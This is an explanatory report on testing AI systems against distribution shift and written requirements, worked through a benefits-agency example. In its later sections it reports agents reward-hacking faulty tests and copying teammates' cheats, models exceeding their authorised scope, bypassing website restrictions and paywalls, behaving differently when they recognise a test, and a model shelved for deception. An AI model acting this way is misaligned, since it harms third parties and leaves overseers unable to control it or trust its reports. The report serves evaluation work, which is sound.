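Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation directly. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 at Indiana. The shortcut raised the test score while making the model worse elsewhere. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison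 between hospitals, which differ in many ways at once.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health-records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

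Epic and the Michigan team measured different things, so the fall to 0.63 can't be attributed to the new patients alone. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that they disagreed over definitions. In the terms above, both the patients and the correct answer *y* had changed.

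The model may also have relied on a shortcut. It used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. A model can score well by flagging the patients whose doctors already suspect one, much as the skin model relied on ink, but this gives those doctors little help.

Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations in which the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

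Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in August 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic had begun work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study can't have prompted the revision. Epic changed the type of model, adopted the international Sepsis-3 clinical definition, and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients.

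The new version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right this time.

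The sites still differed, even though all four had adjusted the model to their own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. False alarms also remained common, since 74% to 87% of patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

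### Underspecification

Shortcuts like the ink come from a conflict between the training data and the task. D'Amour and colleagues identified a problem, underspecification, that can arise without such a conflict. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from *P* but behave differently on other data.

An epidemic forecast is a simple example. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not *β* and *D* separately. For instance, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does *β* = 0.45 with *D* = 4. The two forecasts match for the first weeks. Later, in the standard model, infections peak with about 30% of the population infected at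 once under the first pair of values and about 12% under the second.

A large neural network has the same difficulty with millions of parameters:

1. Many settings of the parameters fit the training data about equally well.
2. Training ends at one of them, partly because of arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and the order in which it sees the examples.
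3. A test on data from *P* can't tell these settings apart, because they all do well on it.
4. Data from *Q* may depend on exactly the features in which they differ.

For the main experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random seed. They then tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on versions with severe artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had first trained on a much bigger image collection. The BiT copies shared that first stage and differed only in their final training on ImageNet.

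The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

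The falls in average accuracy are the usual effect of a shift in inputs, and they are far larger than the differences between copies. The evidence of underspecification is the spread between copies, shown in brackets. The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones a copy two standard deviations above the average would score about 25%, and one two standard deviations below it about 15%. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was little or no guide to its accuracy on damaged images.

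BiT did far better on every test, which is good evidence that scale helps. But scale didn't remove the underspecification, and with altered contrast, BiT's copies varied more than ResNet-50's.

Language models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to build 100 versions of a model that judges how similar two sentences are. The versions matched human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They differed much more in how closely their links between gender and profession matched the real share of women in each job, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

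If the benefits agency retrains its model on the same files with a new random seed, the new model may therefore have the same overall score but a different error rate for delivery-app workers. Stress test results apply only to the model tested, so the agency would have to run the test again.

### Shift in general-purpose language models

*P* is hard to determine for a general-purpose language model. The training data are vast and mostly undisclosed, so an agency usually can't find out whether they included documents like its own. It can still compare the model's test conditions with the conditions in which its staff will use the model.

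Large training sets also help. Text from a large part of the public internet probably includes many descriptions of delivery-app work, whereas old benefit files may include none. A model trained on the internet text therefore receives fewer inputs that are completely new to it, and it can attempt tasks it was not specifically trained for. Even so, its performance can fall sharply when the same task is presented in a different form.

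**Long conversations.** Most tests give a model a complete instruction at once, but people often explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code and querying databases, and split them into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In a maths problem about making snowballs, for example, the user first asked how long the job would take, then gave the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

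Across 15 models, the average score fell from 90% when the models received the whole instruction to 65% when they received it in pieces. The abstract gives the average drop as 39%, apparently calculated differently. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew a lot. The models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early and then stick to it.

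A language model simulated the users, so these weren't natural conversations. Laban and colleagues think models would probably do worse in real ones, because the simulated user always supplied enough information in the end.

The problem has persisted in newer models. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. How far performance fell depended on both the model and the task, and the models that did best with complete instructions were not necessarily the ones whose performance fell least.

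They also tested one possible cause, that a model's earlier replies become part of its later input, by replaying the conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model's own replies probably explain only part of the loss. Single replies sometimes mattered more. Of 237 conversations chosen because the model had done worse in them, 63.7% improved after just one reply was replaced, although some of these would have improved on any second attempt.

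*ThReadMed-QA (2026)* compares GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on real patients' questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 by the second follow-up, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 lost about twice as many points, but it still ended slightly above GPT-4o's starting score. Follow-up questions may also just be harder, a complication that the split instructions avoid.

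Developers can reduce the loss of performance in multi-turn conversations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to a breakdown in communication rather than a lack of ability, and reports that it fell significantly when a separate component rewrote the user's messages as explicit instructions. If an agency planned to use a model with such a component but tested it without one, it would be testing a different system.

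**New tasks.** *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) reports that training on split-up questions recovered much of the loss. The improvement carried over to harder mathematics and to questions about long documents, neither of which was in the training. This is encouraging evidence of generalisation, but it comes from a single family of models and doesn't establish how well a model would do on a task with its own unwritten rules, such as deciding which benefit claims look suspicious.

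The tasks in Laban et al. and Li et al. include calling software functions, but both studies varied how the instructions arrived, not how familiar the functions were. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave when it first uses an agency's own payments software, where a field called "status" might mean something unusual. A mistake there could also be an unintended action, not just a wrong answer, which calls for separate tests.

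An agency's internal files are among the documents least likely to have been in a model's training data. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that retrieval improved answers to questions that require combining several facts, but every retrieval method still did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces. The study didn't compare public documents with private ones, so it doesn't show how much an agency's own abbreviations and old forms will affect the model's answers.

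Retrieval can also help with concept shift. If the income limit changed after the model's training ended, the software can supply the new rule with each claim. The agency would then need to check that the software finds the current rule and that the model applies it instead of the old one.

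## Testing behaviour against written requirements

Suppose the benefits agency says it wants its claims-sorting model to be "accurate and fair". No test could show that the model had fallen short, because the agency hasn't said which claims it means, what counts as a mistake or how many mistakes are too many. It has to write these things down before anyone can test the model.

### From an aim to a requirement

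A testable requirement states the operating domain in which it applies, the behaviour it calls for, the tolerance (how often the model may fall short) and the consequence of failure. One for the claims-sorting model could look like this:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | New claims on the online form, in English or Spanish, under the income rules in force on 1 January |
| Behaviour | The model does not mark "pay" on a claim that two senior caseworkers, working separately from the same file, would both send to review |
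| Tolerance | It does so on at most 3% of such claims overall, and at most 5% of those from delivery-app workers |
| Consequence of failure | The agency does not release the model. If the failure appears in service, caseworkers take over the affected claims until a new version passes |

A model that wrongly marks "pay" on 4% of these claims fails. The line about the two caseworkers is meant to prevent later arguments about what counts as a mistake, like the one between Epic and the Michigan researchers over what counted as sepsis. That line excludes claims on which the caseworkers disagree, so the agency should also report how many there were.

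A model that sent every claim to review would meet this requirement, so the agency needs a second one, for example that the model sends no more than 15% of valid claims to review. Lowering one error rate by moving the model's threshold usually raises the other, so the agency has to set the two limits together.

The tolerance is a judgement about harm. If 2,000 claims a month should go to review, a 3% error rate means 60 wrong payments a month and a 4% rate means 80. The benefits office can compare those numbers with its caseworkers' error rate and the cost of recovering the money.

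According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a requirement must be testable in principle, and somebody must also be able to build a viable test programme for it. The agency could, for example, set a limit of one wrong payment in a million, but it would never have enough checked claims to show that the model met it.

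Some failures are unacceptable at any rate, such as paying a claim in the name of someone who has died. To prevent such payments, the agency would do better to run ordinary code after the model, which checks the death register and blocks the payment. The Department of Defense recommends supplementing conventional testing with formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous ways of checking a system. It is realistic to prove that a few lines of code always block a payment when the register lists a death, but far harder to prove much about the model itself.

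### Methods for testing behaviour

The Department of Defense considers comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict and can vary with small changes in the input, and developers keep altering the systems. The department's test teams therefore find it hard to generalise from particular tests. It is also hard to generalise from tests of the claims-sorting model, so the agency has to choose inputs that are likely to expose a failure, and it has several methods for doing so.

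| Method | What goes in | What the tester checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Simple invented claims that each need one skill | Whether the model gives the known right answer | Skills nobody listed, and claims that need several at once |
| Invariance test | A claim, and a copy with an irrelevant detail changed | Whether the answer stays the same | Two answers that are both wrong |
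| Metamorphic test | Related claims whose right answers may be unknown | Whether the answers relate to each other as they should | Errors that leave the relation intact |
| Combinatorial test | Claims that together cover every pair of listed conditions | Whether each answer is right | Failures that need three or more conditions together |
| Scenario test | A realistic situation that develops over several steps | The actions taken and the final result | Situations nobody wrote |
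| Red teaming | Anything that people trying to cause a failure can devise | Whether any requirement was broken | How often failures happen in ordinary use |

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, a procedure for testing language models that combines the first two methods. The tester lists the skills that a task needs, such as understanding negation, and writes templates with blanks that a program fills in. For the agency, one template might be "I earned [amount] a month until [month], when I lost my job". With 20 amounts and 12 months, this makes 240 claims, and the benefit rules determine the right answer to each. If the model fails mainly when the job ended recently, the developers know where to look, which they could not learn from a single accuracy figure. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many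 bugs as those who didn't.

An invariance test could have caught the form-number shortcut described earlier. The tester takes a real claim, changes only the form number and runs both versions through the model. If the answer changes from "review" to "pay", the model is using something it should ignore. The tester doesn't need to know which answer is right, so old claims that nobody has re-examined can be used.

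Metamorphic tests extend this to changes that should affect the answer in a known direction. Suppose *f*(*x*, *a*) is the model's answer to a claim *x* with declared income *a*. The benefit is for people on low incomes, so for any higher income *b* the tester might require:

if *f*(*x*, *a*) = "review", then *f*(*x*, *b*) = "review"

A model that stops a claim at a declared income of $1,500 a month but pays it at $2,500 breaks this rule, and at least one of its answers is probably wrong. The rule may have exceptions, though, because a claim can look suspicious when the claimant's rent is higher than their declared income, and a higher income could properly settle that doubt. A model that marks every claim "pay" would also pass, so metamorphic tests need to be combined with some tests that have known answers.

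Combinatorial tests can cover every pair of conditions without covering every possible combination. Suppose the agency lists five regions, four kinds of employment, three languages, three types of household and three ways of applying. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 540 combinations, but only 128 pairs of conditions, such as "Spanish and self-employed". Each test claim covers ten pairs. The agency needs at least 20 claims, because region and employment alone make 20 pairs, and a good generating program will usually need only a few more. In ordinary software, one test per pair is often informative, since the same fault tends to recur whenever the two conditions meet. But a learned model may get some self-employed Spanish speakers right and others wrong, so a single success is weak evidence of its error rate for that group.

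Scenario tests suit systems that do more than give one answer. In one such test, a claimant reports a change of address, then sends a bank statement that shows an undeclared account, and the payments software times out as the system tries to pay. The tester checks whether the system noticed the account and whether it paid twice after the time-out. Anthropic uses a similar method to look for harmful behaviour in agents. Its researchers write simulated deployments in which a failure would plausibly do harm, then run models through them with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In earlier scenarios of this sort, they found frontier models taking harmful actions involving blackmail and corporate espionage.

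In red teaming, people (or other models) try to make the system fail. A red team might try 300 phrases in the "circumstances" box and find ten that tend to produce "pay". That would be valuable to know, but 3.3% would not be an estimate of the error rate, because claimants don't choose their words the way a red team does. A red team that finds no failures doesn't show that the model is safe either, because another team with better ideas or more time might have found some.

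### TEVV-Athlon and the Defense Department's guidebook

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a procedure for deciding which tests to run. NIST published it in August as the first public draft of AI 200-2, took comments until 6 October, and intends it for anything from statistical models to agents. An organisation that follows it builds its own assessment, called a "TEVV-Athlon". The assessment uses Events and Tools to produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. At the benefits agency, an Event might be a trial on 2,000 past claims, a Tool might be the program that changes form numbers, and a Block might be wrong payments to delivery-app workers.

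Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the framework's four stages. The agency could work through them as follows:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The benefits office says what it needs to know: whether the model keeps within both limits on wrong payments.
2. **Define and construct.** Testers turn this into measurements, choose the methods and find caseworkers to judge the claims.
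3. **Apply and measure.** They run the tests and record the results for each group of claimants.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** The office works out what the results support. It might conclude that the model is good enough for claims in English, and that it has too few claims in Spanish to say.

Busy organisations are more likely to skip the last stage than any other. Marks, a governance and risk consultant, argues that a good evaluation may give management an uncomfortable answer, and suggests asking what the tests left out.

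Marks reports that NIST also warns in the draft about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. If the agency's developers trained the model on the 240 template claims, its score on them would rise even if it became no better at handling job losses. The agency can reduce this problem by keeping some templates secret and writing new ones for each version. NIST recommends using several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions.

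The framework contains no standard list of tests and no pass mark. In an earlier outline for an international standard on the subject, NIST also planned to help practitioners design suitable tests without prescribing them, because the methods are changing so fast. Marks considers this flexibility part of the framework's value, and it does suit a field in which a sepsis model and a coding agent need different tests. For an accreditation body it is also a weakness, because an organisation could follow every stage and still choose easy tests. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness. Fixing the written requirement before testing, and having someone outside the development team agree to it, would remove much of the freedom to do so.

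The Department of Defense is more direct about when to test. It wants testers involved from early in development, because a learned model goes through many versions and each may need evaluating. It also wants the results to shape how people will use the system, including how far they should trust it. At the benefits agency, a tester who found early on that the model judged self-employed people's claims poorly could suggest sending all of those claims to caseworkers. That change is much easier to make before the agency has trained its staff and written its procedures.

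The guidebook covers models that learn from examples. It excludes AI that follows rules written by people, which it treats as "just software" for testing purposes. This is a first release, and the department left emerging issues in testing generative AI to later ones, so teams testing agents built on language models will need other sources for some of their methods.

### Agents and repeated runs

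An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps and uses tools to act. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its claims-sorting model with an agent that looks up records, writes to claimants and sends payments. A correct payment is no longer enough to show that the system behaved well, because the agent may have opened another person's file while processing the claim. The requirement now has to cover which actions the agent may take as well as the result.

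Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make an error. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its probability of completing a task with 50 steps that must all be right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one, so the estimate is too low for an agent that checks its work.

The same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, even with identical instructions, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and outside tools don't always respond in the same way. Testers therefore repeat each task. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* on each of *k* independent runs, then:

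- the probability that at least one run succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, often called pass@*k*
- the probability that every run succeeds is *p*ᵏ, often written pass^*k*

With a success rate of *p* = 0.9 per run and *k* = 8 runs, the chance that at least one run succeeds is almost exactly 100%, and the chance that all eight succeed is 43%. The first is a reasonable measure for a programmer who can try eight versions of some code and keep one that works. The second is more relevant here because each claimant gets one run, and the agency can't take back the letters sent in the other seven.

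Consistency also matters when two agents have the same average success rate. One agent might always succeed on half of its tasks and always fail on the other half, while another has a 50% chance of success on every task. Both average 50%, but over four runs the first agent's pass^4 is 50% and the second's is about 6%. The first would be much easier to use, because the agency could find out which tasks it fails and give them to people.

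A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows why one run isn't enough to detect rare misconduct either. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, an exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. If each run carried the same risk, an evaluator who ran the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who ran it five times would still have had a 31% chance. A score that recorded only whether the model found the data would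 not have revealed these actions, however many times the exercise was run.

These conditions were unusual, so the rate of 9 in 43 cannot be used to estimate how often the model would misbehave in an office, but the arithmetic applies to any agent.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Organisations increasingly run agents in groups that read and build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in groups. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

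Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

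In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so the automatic check rewarded cheating. The main results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, were:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team with an empty record, not told this | 6% |
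| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with a teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

An evaluator who tested this model on its own would have reported that it usually follows the rule, and would have been badly wrong about a team in which one cheat had got through. The presence of other agents explains only part of the problem, because one sentence about how acceptance worked raised the cheating rate among lone agents to 44%. Testing a single agent with the exact instructions used in service would have revealed much of the problem, so part of the lesson is to test the configuration that will go into use.

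Among the other models, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% when the record contained one accepted cheat, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't establish that Claude models in general are immune.

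Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, although the cheat they saw was nearly always labelled "rejected". Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid attributes the copying to agents treating acceptance as permission. But agents copied rejected cheats as well, so they probably also learned a method from the record that they might not have found themselves.

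Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already recorded as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating evidently depends a good deal on the task.

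The experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the percentages can't be carried over to benefit claims. But the agency could run a similar experiment. If several of its agents shared a log of finished claims, testers could add a claim on which an agent had skipped the identity check, mark it "approved" and count how many other agents then skipped the check.

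There is some support from outside the laboratory. The evaluator METR (2026) found that agents working together in the Hugging Face break-in reached milestones they could not have achieved alone. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes more generally that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups.

### Real websites and models that recognise a test

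On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the websites were run by US federal, state and local agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and notified each agency involved.

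If the only requirement is that the agent obtain some information, a run in which it bypasses a paywall to do so counts as a success. A better requirement would be that the agent must stop when it encounters a restriction and report it. Testers can check this by deliberately placing a restriction in the agent's way, preferably on a website they own.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after these findings. AISI also no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Both decisions seem right, because a test shouldn't harm strangers. But a simulated internet is harder to make convincing, which makes another problem worse.

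Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A language model may recognise a test from invented company names, unusually tidy files or a task that resembles a published benchmark. If it then behaves more carefully than it would in service, the test result is too favourable. A model may also mistake a real network for a simulation and do damage it would otherwise have avoided. These problems matter for an agent, but not for the original claims-sorting model, which only turns a form into "pay" or "review".

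*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Models have improved a great deal since then and may well be better at this too. Because the models were asked directly, the result doesn't show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether its behaviour changes when it does.

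Testers can examine how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by changing the cues that suggest a test while keeping the task the same. In its study of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm, so a mistaken belief that nothing was real can't fully explain its behaviour. A developer with access to a model's internal workings can also suppress the signals associated with recognising a test and check whether the model behaves differently.

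An agency that buys its model from a supplier usually can't do that, but it can build its tests from real past cases with the names changed, and copy the message formats and delays of its live software. It can later compare the test results with what the agent does in service. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the tests, although distribution shift could also cause one.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

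Even imperfect tests can change a developer's decision to release a model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected to use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not, after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

OpenAI had called the model state-of-the-art on computer use, software engineering and several other kinds of work. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting its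 actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

Comparing a new version with its predecessor is useful when nobody knows what the right absolute limit is. An agency that can't say how often an agent may exceed its instructions can at least refuse a new version that does so more often than the old one. However, a poor first version sets a low standard for those that follow.

Much also depended on the developer in this case. OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard for passing them and gave up a release that it presumably wanted. If it had instead added GPT-6.1 Astra to its government service as an adaptive change, FedRAMP's rules would not have required it to tell agencies about either result.

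## How many tests a claim about failure needs

Some wrong payments are much worse than others. If the claims-sorting model approves a payment to someone whose income is slightly over the limit, the agency can often recover the money. If it marks "pay" on a claim whose documents show that the bank account belongs to somebody else, a thief gets the money and the claimant gets nothing. Suppose the agency calls this a serious error and sets a separate limit for it, because it could easily go unnoticed in an overall error rate of 3% or 4%. The agency then has to work out how many claims to test.

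### Tests without a failure

Let *p* be the probability of a serious error on any one claim. If the tests are independent, the model gets through *n* of them without a serious error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The agency wants a model that fails this often to have only a small chance, *α*, of getting through:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *α*, so *n* ≥ ln(*α*) / ln(1 − *p*)

The usual choice is *α* = 0.05, or 95% confidence. The table is based on the assumptions that the agency receives 10,000 claims a month and that two caseworkers each spend ten minutes on every test claim.

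| Serious error rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Caseworkers' time | Serious errors a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 hours | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 hours | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10,000 hours | 1 |

95% confidence means that a model with a serious error rate of 1 in 100 or worse would pass all 299 tests at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being better than 1 in 100, because that chance also depends on how good the model was likely to be before the test.

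A shortcut called the rule of three is that *n* clean tests support a failure rate of at most about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. For example, 600 clean tests support a rate of at most about 0.5%.

One serious error in 299 tests weakens the claim considerably, because the results then support a rate of about 1.6% instead of 1%. To support 1%, the agency would have needed 473 tests with one failure, or 628 with two. It also has to choose the number of tests in advance. If it runs 299 tests, sees one failure and adds another 174 in the hope of seeing no more, a model with a 1% rate has a 7.6% chance of passing at either the first or the second stage.

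Even a model with a serious error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 tests without a serious error only 22% of the time. An agency that doesn't want to reject such models needs to run more tests and allow some failures.

A serious error is possible only on claims with somebody else's bank account, so the agency can save a lot of work by testing only those. If 1 claim in 200 is of this kind, and the model misses at most 1 in 50 of them, the overall rate of serious errors is at most 1 in 10,000. Establishing the 1 in 50 limit takes only 149 tests on such claims, with no misses. But the saving depends on the share of such claims staying at 1 in 200. If a wave of fraud raised it to 1 in 50, there could be four times as many serious errors.

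### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that the test claims come from the conditions of use, that the system stays the same, and that someone reliably recognises failures. AI systems can break all of these assumptions.

Near-duplicate tests break independence. Suppose the testers write 15 templates for claims with a suspicious bank account, and a program fills in each one in 20 ways. The model passes all 300 tests, which looks like enough to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 100 on such claims. But if the model treats every version of a template alike, it has really passed only 15 tests, and those support a rate of at most 18%. When the versions are only partly alike, a standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough answer:

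effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of versions of each template and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two versions. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 tests count as about 29 independent tests and support a rate of about 10%. If *ρ* is 0.1, they count as about 103 and support a rate of about 2.9%. The testers can't estimate *ρ* from a run without failures, because every result is the same, so the cautious choice is to count templates instead of tests.

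The conditions of use matter as much. If delivery-app workers made 1% of the old claims, a random sample of 299 would contain about three of theirs, and three tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Smith and colleagues recommend comparing the evaluation data with a sample from the place of use, which can at least reveal an obvious mismatch. Random sampling is also a poor way to estimate failures caused by a fraudster who has found a phrase that produces "pay".

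Strictly speaking, retraining the model or switching to a supplier's new version resets the count to zero. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repairs to ordinary software. They thought that only a long run without a failure from the fix could give confidence that it had introduced no new fault. The agency can reuse its checked claims on the new model, provided that nobody has trained or tuned the model on them.

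Finally, the checker may be wrong. If caseworkers notice only 80% of serious errors, 299 clean results support a maximum serious error rate of 1.25%, not 1%. A language model used as the checker to save time may do worse, because it could miss the same errors that the claims-sorting model makes. The checker may also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 claim in 1,000, even a perfect model has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 claims without a flag, so somebody should re-examine each one that is raised.

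### Statistical guidance for AI evaluations

Most AI benchmarks report an average score, which is also less certain when questions are related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends grouping related questions when calculating the score's standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty. On some popular benchmarks, this makes the standard error more than three times as large.

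NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The claims-sorting model gives the same answer every time, so a single run on 300 past claims measures its benchmark accuracy on them exactly, but the agency still doesn't know how it will do on other claims. A language model's answers vary, so running each question ten times gives a better estimate of its benchmark accuracy, but the sample still contains only 300 different questions.

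NIST also demonstrates a type of statistical model that estimates question difficulty and AI model ability together. This can give more precise results, but evaluators have more assumptions to check.

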